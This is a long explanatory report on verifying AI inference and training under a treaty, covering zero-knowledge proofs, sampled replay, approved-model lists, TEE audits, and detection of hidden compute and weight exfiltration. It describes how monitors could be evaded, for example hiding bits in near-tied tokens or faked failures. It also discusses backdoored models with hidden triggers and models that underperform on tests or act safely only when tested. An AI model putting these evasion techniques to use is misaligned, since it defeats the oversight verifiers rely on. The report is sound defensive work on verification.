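In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on a much larger model. According to Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, FlashProve hides the weights of a Llama 4 model with about 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion. On one Nvidia H100 chip it proves about 111 tokens a second, over 40 times as many as zkLLM managed on an older chip with a model that used slightly fewer weights per token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,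 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

FlashProve has limits that matter for a treaty. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but less strictly. The integer version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Anthropic's team used the proof checker Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and leaks nothing, but they tested the programs that implement it without proving them correct. A programming error could still let a false proof pass or expose the weights.

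Solberg's system covers whole answers, including the random choice of tokens and where the answer stops. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, and its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary inference. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that anyone who collected about 20,000 of them could recover secret weights. Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

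FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, but its commitment also has a limited life. The developer has to make a new one after at most 688,127 batches. Song explains that whenever each proof publicly opens a few places in an encoded copy of the weights, someone who collects enough of these openings can solve for the rest. FlashProve-Next checks the openings inside the proof, so they never become public and the commitment can be used indefinitely. The encoded copy takes 32 to 64 bytes per weight, or up to 64 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

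### Checking only part of a computation

FlashProve-Next also avoids converting the model to integers. The operator serves the normal model, records the intermediate results, and then commits to them. For a random sample of steps, the proof shows that the recorded output follows from the recorded inputs, allowing for the chip's expected rounding error.

Song's method is designed to hide the weights, the operator's hidden prompts and the model's private reasoning. It is eventually meant to hide most of the architecture too, but the current version still reveals the model's rough dimensions. The method assumes that the chip's rounding stays within limits declared in advance. Song tested those limits on almost four million pieces of honest computation from five models and had no false alarms.

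The samples provide strong evidence against large-scale cheating but little evidence against small changes. With the default settings, an operator could falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song thinks these settings are enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model. A treaty verifier would need stricter settings, because an operator could hide a great deal of information in a few replaced tokens.

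The default takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. If half of a group is false, the chance that every sample misses the false half is 2^−105. Song assumes that a cheater could secretly try up to 2^64 versions of the record, which raises the chance of success to about 2^−41. Lowering the tolerated false fraction from a half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much computing.

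A lighter version needs only 153 samples, because someone other than the operator supplies the random choices. This would suit a treaty, where the verifier could make those choices after the operator had committed to the record. Proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion weights still took 450 seconds on a GPU, and Song has not yet finished the argument that this version leaks nothing.

Another method saves far more time by giving up secrecy and exactness. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to every activation in a forward pass. The verifier picks one number in the output and checks that it follows from the previous layer's activations and the committed weights. It then picks one of those activations at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the prompt.

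The verifier follows a path because isolated checks often missed a substituted model. In the experiments, discrepancies appeared mainly in the later layers, so checking an early layer would usually miss the substitution. A path has to cross the later layers and end at the real input. Anchuri and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, and it detected every forgery they tried. Producing the evidence took milliseconds instead of minutes.

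However, the method's security argument covers only models that behave very differently from the declared one. Because each check reveals some activations and weights, rival states would have to run it inside an auditing environment, where a full replay would give stronger evidence. The method might still be useful there as a first check that takes little compute.

### Proving training

Training is much harder to prove than inference, for the same reasons it is harder to replay. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this estimate applies only to systems that prove the entire computation in converted arithmetic.

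In one design, the developer commits to the initial weights, the training data and a description of the training procedure before the run begins. During training, it commits to six sets of intermediate results per layer at each step, while network taps hash the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step, which the developer reruns on ordinary chips. A proof program then checks a random sample of the results against the commitments, following the chips' rounding rules.

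With 4,605 sampled numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the results is

0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20.

The auditor never sees the weights, data or architecture. The developer can also commit to a limit on total computing, and each proof shows that the running total is below that limit.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mainly because the software has to give repeatable results. The developer would also store recent copies of the weights. Each copy takes about 810 gigabytes, so storing one per step for 100 steps would take about 81 terabytes.

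These estimates are for a system that nobody has built. Peigné and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. They say nobody has demonstrated this in zero knowledge for a model with even a million weights, though they cite a system that proves single fine-tuning steps on models of up to 13 billion weights. That system trains only a small add-on and uses converted arithmetic. Their own design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and traffic inside a server, so it would miss much of how developers now train frontier models.

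### Choosing between a room and a proof

Computing time is no longer the main argument against proofs of inference, because a verifier needs proofs for only a sample of requests. Cankaya's smaller example of a daily audit covers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, or 19.2 million tokens. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about two days to prove them. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of active weights, a model with 100 billion would need about 12 chips to finish within a day. The actual number would be higher, because longer texts take more computation per token, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the chips in a data centre with 100,000.

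A bigger obstacle is that the commercial systems prove something slightly different from what a treaty requires. FlashProve and FlashProve-Next treat the prompt and the answer as public because the customer already has both. Under a treaty, the proof would have to hide them and show that they match the hash from the network tap. This seems to require little extra computation. By Peigné and colleagues' figures, proving the hash of 150 packets of about 200 bytes each would take roughly as much computation as proving 39,000 of the model's multiplications, and a large model performs billions for every token.

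The auditing environment has a clearer advantage in screening, because its computers can read a conversation and run any program that both parties have signed. With proofs, the operator would have to run the screening program itself and prove the result. If the program were another large language model, that would require a second computationally intensive proof.

A proof makes it easier to keep secrets from the verifier, because none of the verifier's equipment handles them. But the operator has to trust the mathematics and software, since it can't take back a proof that turns out to reveal something. Failures can leak information here too. Song points out that if rounding sometimes prevents an honest operator from producing a proof, and these failures depend on hidden activations, the pattern of failures reveals something about those activations.

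For now, the auditing environment is the more realistic way to check a frontier model's inference, because ordinary replay already works on long texts and unmodified models. Once proofs can handle long texts and match the operator's actual arithmetic, they could replace it for the narrower task of showing that a committed model produced an answer. Auditors would then need the environment only for screening and would open fewer records.

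### Whose computer, and whose enclosure?

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a similar system that records traffic and issues random challenges. The operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs closely predicts the chosen output. The paper offers three ways to repeat the computation confidentially.

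In one arrangement, the verifier's computer does the work inside an enclosure controlled by the operator. The verifier can trust the result and run any checks the parties have agreed on, while the operator has to stop the computer from leaking the weights. Cankaya's design is closest to this arrangement, but it also uses the operator's and a third party's computers to check the verifier's.

Another arrangement puts the operator's computer inside the verifier's enclosure. The weights stay on a machine that the operator trusts, and the verifier controls the walls and cables so that the machine can't use other computers outside. The operator would still worry about hidden sensors in the walls. The verifier would learn less, because it could not read the program that reproduced the output. The third arrangement, a zero-knowledge proof, needs no enclosure.

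A verifier that can't read the program needs another way to tell permitted work from forbidden work. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes looking for a property that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks, so that developers would not have to reveal confidential information. Finding that property could show that a data centre was not training a frontier model. To identify the model being run, the verifier would also need the enclosure to hash the weights as they entered and compare the hash with a commitment.

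## How would a list of approved models be enforced?

A replay or a proof can show that a particular set of weights produced a recorded answer. To enforce an approved-model list, the verifier also has to confirm that those weights are on the list, and the states have to agree on the criteria for approving a model.

### From a checkpoint to a list entry

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in May. Under Cankaya's sample rules, an independent body already holds commitments to the weights. The developer adds commitments to the scaffold and to anything else used to run the model or bring out its abilities. Evaluators then run an agreed set of tests. If the model passes, its hashes go on the list and operators may use it from June.

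In July, the verifier challenges an answer from one of the operator's pods. The operator declares that the approved model produced it. The computers in the auditing environment replay the request and also check whether the hash of the weights is on the list.

Both the hash check and the replay are necessary. If an operator secretly ran a different model and handed over the approved weights, their hash would match the list, but the replay would fail because those weights would not give the recorded answer. If the operator handed over the weights it had used, the replay would succeed, but their hash would not be on the list.

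Cankaya calls this check unambiguous because two hashes either match or differ, with no interpretation needed. But it works only if the replay is reliable. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a signature that ties an output to the state of a machine, so that nobody can swap in another output later. The signature does not show that the model would give that output for that input. Showing this requires rerunning the model under the same numerical conditions.

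The check also depends on what the list entry covers. A hash of the weights leaves out much of what determines how a model behaves.

### What counts as the same model

Some changes to a model give its weights a new hash even though nobody would call the result a new model, while others greatly alter its behaviour without changing the hash. The table covers six common cases. Its replay column assumes that the operator falsely declares it ran the approved version unchanged.

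| Change | Does the hash of the weights change? | Does replay fail? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed version | Yes | Yes | Test each version, or check how the developer made it |
| Small add-on | Only if the developer merges it into the weights | Usually | Commit to every file of learned numbers |
| New system prompt | No | Usually | Approve fixed prompts, or test the model with many prompts |
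| Changed scaffold | No | Only if the auditor reruns the scaffold too | Limit the tools and permissions |
| Several models in one service | No, each keeps its own | Yes, for requests that an undeclared model answered | Name the model behind each answer |
| Weekly update | Yes | Usually | Retest before use |

**Compressed versions.** Operators often store weights in fewer bits to save memory. The safest rule is to test every version. It takes less work to test only the original and confirm that the compressed version came from it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes compressing the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which then signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. An auditing environment could instead repeat the compression. But a known origin does not guarantee the same behaviour. In the paper's tests,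 a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the 16-bit version, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

**Add-ons.** LoRA, a popular training method, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns two thin matrices. The software adds their product to a large weight matrix. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million numbers, a rank-64 add-on has only 512,000 numbers. If the operator keeps the add-on in a separate file, the hash of the original weights stays the same. A replay without the add-on might still give the same short answer, so the verifier would need an activation fingerprint or a longer text to be sure of detecting it.

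A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message, such as an instruction to discuss only banking. An operator can change it and still pass both the hash check and the replay, as long as it declares the new prompt truthfully. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that auditors should examine whole systems because the same weights can behave differently depending on the provider, region or date.

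An entry on the list could specify the prompt as well as the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a public, signed manifest that lists approved hashes for the model, the prompt template, the marking criteria and the software. Approving a fixed prompt suits an agency that uses one prompt for one task, but it would not suit a general chatbot, because business customers write their own system prompts and users could type the same instructions into the conversation. Evaluators would have to test such a model with many prompts, and require a fixed one only where the model's safety depended on it.

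A scaffold can turn a model that only writes text into an agent that browses the web, runs programs and sends messages. Each forward pass replays correctly under any scaffold, because the model only continues the text it receives. So the auditor would have to check the scaffold separately, by rerunning its code with the recorded replies from websites and other tools. Limiting what an agent may do is more practical than approving every line of code, because some scaffolds run on the customer's computer, outside the operator's control, and many agents write new programs as they work.

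Duddu, Caulfield and He built such a limit in *KNOX* (2026). For each user request, their system lists the expected tool calls and permitted system operations. A monitor checks every action against this list, blocks any action that isn't on it, and records its decision. The system also produces signed evidence that includes a hash of the weights. Producing this evidence added less than 1% overhead on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. However, the system runs inside TEEs, and its design assumes that their manufacturers are trustworthy and that nobody physically attacks the hardware. It also relies on a language model to judge whether an action complies with regulations.

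**Several models.** A service may send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes how an outsider can detect substituted or mixed-in models from answers alone. The auditor uses answers from known models to set the tests and thresholds before questioning the suspect service. Replay would give a treaty verifier stronger evidence, provided the manifest names the model that produced each answer. The states would still have to decide whether two approved models that correct each other's work need approval as a pair.

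**Updates.** A model updated weekly and served in three compressed versions would need 156 list entries a year. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. They suggest keeping a secure record of changes, which could show that one model differs only slightly from another, and limiting how much a model may change before widespread use. But small changes to the weights can have large effects. Known attacks can plant a hidden behaviour in an 8-billion-weight model by editing four of its layers. Briefly retesting every update, and running the full tests every few months, would be safer than limiting the size of changes.

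Commercial auditors face the same problem of definition. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing methods either accuse honest providers that have made authorised changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. It proposes including the authorised configurations in the claim, then testing whether any one of them explains all the evidence. Each entry in a treaty's list could likewise specify the permitted number formats, add-ons, reasoning settings and tools as well as the weights. The check would remain unambiguous, but the states would have to negotiate much longer entries.

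### Tying a test result to the weights

A developer could submit one model for testing and then deploy a more dangerous one. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest hashing the weights and code during training, testing and deployment, and comparing the hashes.

The developer also has to commit before it sees the tests. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a company that knows the test data could build a model to fit it. An insurer's model, for example, could do well on the test cases and still reject many valid claims afterwards. Keeping the tests secret even after the evaluation would let evaluators use them again. Petrie and colleagues add that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities when answering them, or to behave safely only then.

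The evaluator then has secret questions and the developer has secret weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report a trial that kept both secret. They loaded Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a TEE on an Nvidia H100, together with private questions that no model had processed before. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute used the same method for separate questions about harms specific to Singapore.

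The method lets each side inspect the other's code before it runs. Either side may black out the secret parts, as long as software confirms that those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out. In the trial, some of Google's code relied on proprietary operations that could not be checked this way, and the evaluators accepted the risk. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing, which a rival state probably would not do. Larger models would need protected clusters of many chips, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing did.

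### Attestable Audits

Trask and colleagues protected the test itself. Schnabl and colleagues also link its result to the answers that users later receive. After the optional compression step, their protocol works as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor check that a TEE has started the agreed software, then send it the encrypted model, test code and test data.
2. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of all three.
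3. When a user wants an answer, a new TEE loads the model and stops if its hash does not match the record. Otherwise it answers, and signs a statement linking the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

The prototype ran the 4-bit Llama model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves had no access to AI chips, so everything ran on CPUs. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary Nvidia L40S chip.

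The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 for the same number of CPU cores without an enclave and $0.12 for the Nvidia chip. The enclave therefore made the work 2.2 times as expensive, and the prototype cost about 48 times as much as the Nvidia chip. The paper's figure of 21.7 seems to compare the Nvidia chip with the CPUs without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on AI chips with built-in TEEs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

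Users have to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon. TEEs from different makers could repeat the test, and each party could then choose which result to believe. But every extra TEE would hold the weights and the questions, and a single compromised one could leak them.

Rival states could keep the protocol's records but replace the TEE with the clusters in the auditing environment, which would run the tests and release the score only if they agreed on it. The clusters would replay a random sample of answers instead of signing every one. The states would no longer need to trust one manufacturer, but the verifier's own cluster would handle the weights of a model that might not yet be in use.

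### AFTUNE and later training

Developers keep training models after approval, so a verifier may want to know exactly how a new version came from an approved one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which checks both fine-tuning and inference without running the main computation in a TEE.

AFTUNE divides fine-tuning into blocks, each covering, for example, four layers over eight training steps. The operator hashes the values that pass between blocks and sends the hashes to the customer as commitments. Later, the customer picks some blocks at random. A TEE loads only those parts of the model, repeats their calculations and compares the results with the stored values. Since one block's output is the next block's input, the blocks form a chain that leads back to the original weights and the customer's data. For inference, AFTUNE divides only the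 layers into blocks, because the weights do not change.

On models with 8 and 14 billion weights, this made fine-tuning 11–36% slower and inference 4–15% slower. Checking one block of an inference request took 6 to 27 seconds. The chance of detection depends on how much the operator changed. If the operator swapped the whole model during one stage of training, checking a fifth of all blocks would catch it 87% of the time with four-layer blocks and 98% with two-layer blocks. If the operator tampered with a tenth of the weights, checking half the blocks would catch it only 50% of the time with four-layer blocks and 75% with two-layer blocks.

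AFTUNE accepts small numerical differences between the original run and the check. With the common 16-bit format bfloat16, the accepted differences were large enough to hide deliberate changes to a model's activations during inference. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check inference. This would be a heavy burden for operators that use 16 bits or fewer to save memory. Exact replay would avoid the problem because it accepts no numerical differences.

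AFTUNE relies on Intel's TEEs and assumes that the developer published a hash of the original model before contracting with the customer. Jin and colleagues reason that the developer could not have prepared an attack on a customer it did not yet know. That reasoning fails between rival states, because a developer that planned to cheat could build hidden behaviour into the original model. AFTUNE would then correctly confirm that later versions descended from that model.

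### A matching model may still be unsafe

The list check establishes which model ran. Whether that model is safe depends on the tests it passed. Scher and Thiergart expect improving those tests to take much longer than securing them.

Scher and Thiergart give several reasons why a test might miss a dangerous ability. Evaluators may have too little time or access, or someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out. The developer, or the model itself, may deliberately underperform. Some risks appear only when a model interacts with the outside world. They think it may be impossible to show that tests have revealed everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

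Hidden behaviours are even harder to find. Suppose a model writes secure code unless the prompt contains a certain sequence of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10^53 possible sequences, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. If someone used the trigger after approval, the hash would match and the replay would reproduce the insecure code exactly. Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open problem, and asks whether a reasonable chance of discovery might deter developers from planting them.

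Enforcing the list would be useful even if the tests are weak. If researchers found a backdoor a year after approval, the operator's records would show which answers the model had written, and the auditing environment could search a sample of them for the trigger.

### Who approves a model, and who can withdraw it

Admitting a new model takes judgement, as Cankaya acknowledges. The working paper proposes updating the standard tests as the science improves, but does not settle who would choose them or set the pass mark. Scher and Thiergart mention an international committee that would review developers' safety arguments.

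If each state approved its own models, it could approve whatever it wanted to use, but if each needed the other's consent, either could block its rival's products for commercial or military reasons. The states could compromise by agreeing on the pass mark in advance, approving any model that reached it, and leaving only disputed cases to a committee. They would also have to agree on who may write the secret questions, since a hostile evaluator could make the test impossible to pass.

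The committee would need to date each withdrawal and set a deadline for replacing the model. If it withdrew a model on 10 June and gave operators seven days to replace it, an answer the model produced on 12 June would be legal, but the same answer on 20 June would be a violation. The verifier could distinguish the two by when it received the hashes. A public log of every change to the list, like the one proposed for grant evaluation, would stop either state from rewriting the rules afterwards. The committee would also need to record which compressed versions and updates came from the withdrawn model, because they might have the same flaw but different hashes.

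### Models used only inside a company

Cankaya's rule requires approval even for models that never leave the company that made them. Otherwise, a state could keep its most capable models off the market and use them freely. Scher and Thiergart point out that outsiders can test a public model and observe its economic effects, while a secret one is much harder to assess. Two of the most important uses of advanced AI, developing more AI and carrying out cyber operations, may leave few visible signs.

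A strict ban on running unapproved models would be unworkable, however, because evaluators have to run a model before they can approve it. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate answers while its weights keep changing, and none of these temporary versions could go through the full tests. The agreement would have to permit declared training and testing, perhaps on isolated pods, and treat a model as deployed once anyone used its answers for other work. This boundary would be hard to draw for a company that trains its models on real research tasks, because the same answers could improve both the model and the company's next product.

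## How can the verifier rule out computation that was never declared?

Even if everything an operator declares is true, its chips may do forbidden work that it never declares. If answering customers' questions keeps a pod busy for only 14 hours a day, the operator could use the other 10 to train a secret model. Replay can't expose this, because the verifier can only challenge traffic that crossed the network tap, and the training traffic stays inside the pod.

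The secret model is of little use inside the pod, though, because the operator has to get its weights, or at least its answers, out to benefit from it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* therefore proposes limiting how much of the outgoing traffic could be anything but the product of declared work. The more accurately a permitted computation predicts each token, the less other information the operator can send. The taps designed by Cankaya and colleagues follow the same principle, stopping the export of hidden work's results but not the work itself.

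### How much an answer can hide

A token can carry hidden information only if the operator had a choice of tokens. If the verifier would accept either of two tokens at some point in an answer, the operator can use that choice to send one bit. If the verifier would accept *k* tokens, the token can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, and the limit for a whole answer is the sum of the limits for its tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so without checking, each token could carry about 17 bits.

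*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* measured how far replay lowers this limit. The paper considers hackers who might steal a company's weights by hiding them in a chatbot's answers, but an operator could export secret results in the same way. As in *DiFR*, a trusted server reruns a sample of requests with the recorded random seed and judges whether rounding could explain each token. If that is unlikely, the server checks whether the token was among the model's highest-scoring choices, and labels it suspicious if it was and dangerous if it was not.

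The experiments used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and four open models with up to 30 billion weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token. The paper reports a false-positive rate below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its main text. A verifier checking a million honest tokens would raise up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

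### From a tenth of a bit to a stolen model

A tenth of a bit is very little, but a large cluster produces a great many tokens. Cankaya and colleagues consider one with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second.

A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so the operator could send it out in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. This assumes the worst case, in which every chip serves customers at full speed and the operator manipulates every answer.

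*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* is much more optimistic. It estimates that stealing a model of this size would take more than 200 days. Both estimates assume the same 200-fold reduction, but the longer one is for a company that sends out about a terabyte a day. At 17 bits per token, the cluster of 200,000 chips could send out about 73 terabytes a day.

Dividing the cluster into isolated pods would help the verifier. A pod of 256 chips could leak only about 51,000 bits per second, so it would need about five years to send a terabyte. Pods secretly training a model together would also have to exchange their results through the taps at the same slow rate. This protection is weaker for declared training, which may need a pod as large as the whole cluster.

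### Catching a slow leak

Honest answers also contain unexpected tokens, so the verifier needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The simplest rule is to raise one at the first dangerous token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested this rule on simulated streams of 250 answers from four models. It raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest streams and completely missed one type of leak.

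Their alternative combines weak evidence from many answers. A score starts at 1, and after each answer the verifier multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a token that differs from the replay by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. The number *q* is a cautious estimate of how often this happens in honest answers, and λ controls how much each answer changes the score. If *q* is 0.2 and λ is 1, an answer with such a token multiplies the score by 1.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. When a fifth of answers contain one, the average factor is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. If a leak makes such tokens more common, the score tends to grow.

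The verifier keeps seven scores, for margins of different sizes, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only if the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same as when the verifier measured honest answers.

The method caught every leak by an attacker who did not know the random seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An operator would know the seed, however, and could limit its changes to tokens where two choices were almost tied. For Qwen3-32B, the method still caught every such leak at 0.026 bits per token, typically within 85 answers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed every such leak at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's unaltered answers varied more between runs. At that rate, the cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte in about eight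 days, though a longer stream of answers might expose the leak.

### What exact replay would change

The remaining tenth of a bit exists because the verifier tolerates rounding differences. Cankaya's experiments suggest that a replay of inference can reproduce every token exactly. If it did, the operator could hide nothing in the tokens of a checked answer, provided the parties also fixed the random seed in advance, for instance with a coin-flip protocol. Without a fixed seed, the operator could try many seeds and pick one whose answer carried a message.

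Cankaya and colleagues suggest that if exact replay proved impractical, the device at the tap could choose the tokens. For each token, the servers would send it the scores of about 50 candidates. The device would add just enough noise to mask rounding differences, pick a token, and send its choice back. They estimate that this would add less than 0.02% to the time per token, but they have not tested whether it would preserve answer quality.

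Some information could still get out even if no tokens are altered. Ten packets going to ten customers can leave in about 3.6 million orders, enough to convey almost 22 bits. The device can close most of this channel by sending a fixed number of packets per connection in a fixed order. The operator could still choose when connections open and close, and Cankaya and colleagues do not estimate how much information that could convey.

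The operator could also convey information by faking breakdowns, since the point at which an answer breaks off can encode a number. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from hardware failures during a training run at Meta that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day. If each failure interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, it can convey about 13 bits, for a total of roughly 1,000 bits a day. The operator could convey more by faking extra failures, but would risk attracting attention.

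### Keeping the tap the only way out

All these limits work only if no data leaves except through the tap. An employee could defeat them in an afternoon by carrying out a one-terabyte drive. Inspectors would have to find every cable, watch for new ones, and control what people carry and what equipment moves in and out, including broken drives.

Computers can also signal through radio waves, their power supply or changes in heat. Cankaya and colleagues compare the problem to an insider threat, because the operator wants to communicate secretly with its own machines in a building it controls. They leave physical monitoring outside their design, although the design depends on it.

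The taps do not limit hidden messages in prompts and uploaded files, so an operator could also send a pod a secret program and all the data it needed. The tap would hash this traffic, but to detect the program, the verifier would have to recognise it in a sample of the traffic.

### Wiping the memory

A verifier could periodically make the operator erase a pod's memory, which would destroy any hidden results. One method is to fill the memory with random data and check that the servers can return it. If the random data takes up all the space, nothing else can have survived. The operator then reloads the approved models and resumes work.

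The main difficulty is the time this takes. samdorey estimates from experiments with Nvidia H200 chips that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because writing to disks is slow. A GB200 compute tray without disks or other permanent storage would take about 43 minutes. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of the pod's working time, while a 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%.

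Designers disagree about whether wiping is necessary. One critic asked why it matters what a server has in memory if the verifier checks every bit that leaves it. A supporter replied that wiping is a backup in case the checks miss something, and suggested keeping disks out of the monitored racks to avoid the slowest step.

The critic did think wiping could be useful when combined with strict limits on traffic between racks. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack would take about 28 hours to send a full update for a model with a trillion 8-bit weights. Racks secretly training a model together would lose much of their progress if they were wiped before they could share it.

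The critic's objection would be decisive if unexplained output were zero and the agreement lasted forever. Neither is certain, so an operator could train a secret model, leave it in the pod, and collect it when the agreement ended. Wiping the pod would prevent this, but not short jobs that finished and sent out their results between wipes.

### Accounting for the chips' time

The verifier can also look for spare capacity by comparing the declared work with what the pod could have done. Suppose a pod has 256 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and the operator declares 400,000 tokens per second from a model with 40 billion active weights. At two operations per weight, this accounts for

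2 × 40 billion × 400,000 = 3.2 × 10^16 operations per second,

or only an eighth of the pod's capacity. This gap is not necessarily suspicious. When a model writes an answer, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that they typically use three to five times less of their capacity when writing an answer than when reading a prompt.

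Accounting for time would be better. An auditor could run the declared software on similar chips, measure how long the declared batches should take, and ask the operator to explain any remaining time. But a hidden program could use the arithmetic circuits while the declared program waited for memory. The declared work would then probably run a little slower, and the operator could blame the delay on a busy network. Cankaya and colleagues say a system like theirs needs this kind of accounting, along with taps on the pod's internal network, but they do not estimate how small a gap an auditor could detect.

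### Keeping the chips busy

The verifier could try to use up spare capacity instead of measuring it. Monfared and colleagues, whose memory test can detect when data has moved off a chip, also timed chips solving computational puzzles. If another program is using the same circuits, the answers arrive late. Some puzzles required searching through many hashes, some required a long chain of sequential steps, and some required multiplying large matrices, which is also most of the computation in running a language model.

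On an Nvidia T4 chip, a language model using 9 gigabytes of memory delayed the hash puzzles more than one using 2 gigabytes. In the memory test, an H100 took over 350 milliseconds longer to respond when its 60 gigabytes of random data had moved to the host computer.

These tests also interfere with honest work. The puzzles used extra power, and the hash and step-by-step puzzles noticeably slowed a language model running on the same chip. The memory test hardly slowed it but took up most of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A late answer shows only that the chip was busy, possibly with a customer's request. Monfared and colleagues did not calculate how often their tests would miss hidden work or raise false alarms, and they describe the results as indicators that a determined adversary might evade.

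### Measuring power

An electricity meter outside the chip is harder for the operator to manipulate than software on the chip. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy measured should put an upper bound on how much work the chip could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight this bound is when the operator is trying to cheat.

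The difficulty is that the same operation can use very different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, mainly depending on the numbers involved. Multiplying zeros is cheap because few transistors have to switch. An operator could choose cheap numbers for the declared work, let the verifier assume expensive ones, and spend the difference on hidden work:

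hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about declared work + uncertainty about idle power) ÷ energy per hidden operation,

where both uncertainties are amounts of energy. A hidden 8-bit operation cost as little as 0.51 trillionths of a joule, so each declared operation could free enough energy for about two hidden ones. The hidden work also needs time on the chip, so it is greatest when the declared work takes up about 42% of the chip's capacity.

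In that case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity for 16-bit operations. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast. This is an upper limit that a real cheater might not reach. But Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of honest and dishonest runs that used the same energy, and the dishonest runs hid work equal to as much as 0.41 of capacity.

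Further knowledge or assumptions lower the limit. Each row of this table keeps the conditions above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Energy used, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 |
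| The chip was never in its low-power cold state | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit near 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no method of observing the clock is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might work.

Even 5.9% of a large data centre's capacity would be a lot of hidden computation. In Gloria Z's example of 10,000 chips, an operator that hid that much would reach the stricter training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 20 days. The 5.9% figure also may not apply to a whole data centre, because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips, using the chips' own energy counters, and have no formula for many chips that share power and cooling.

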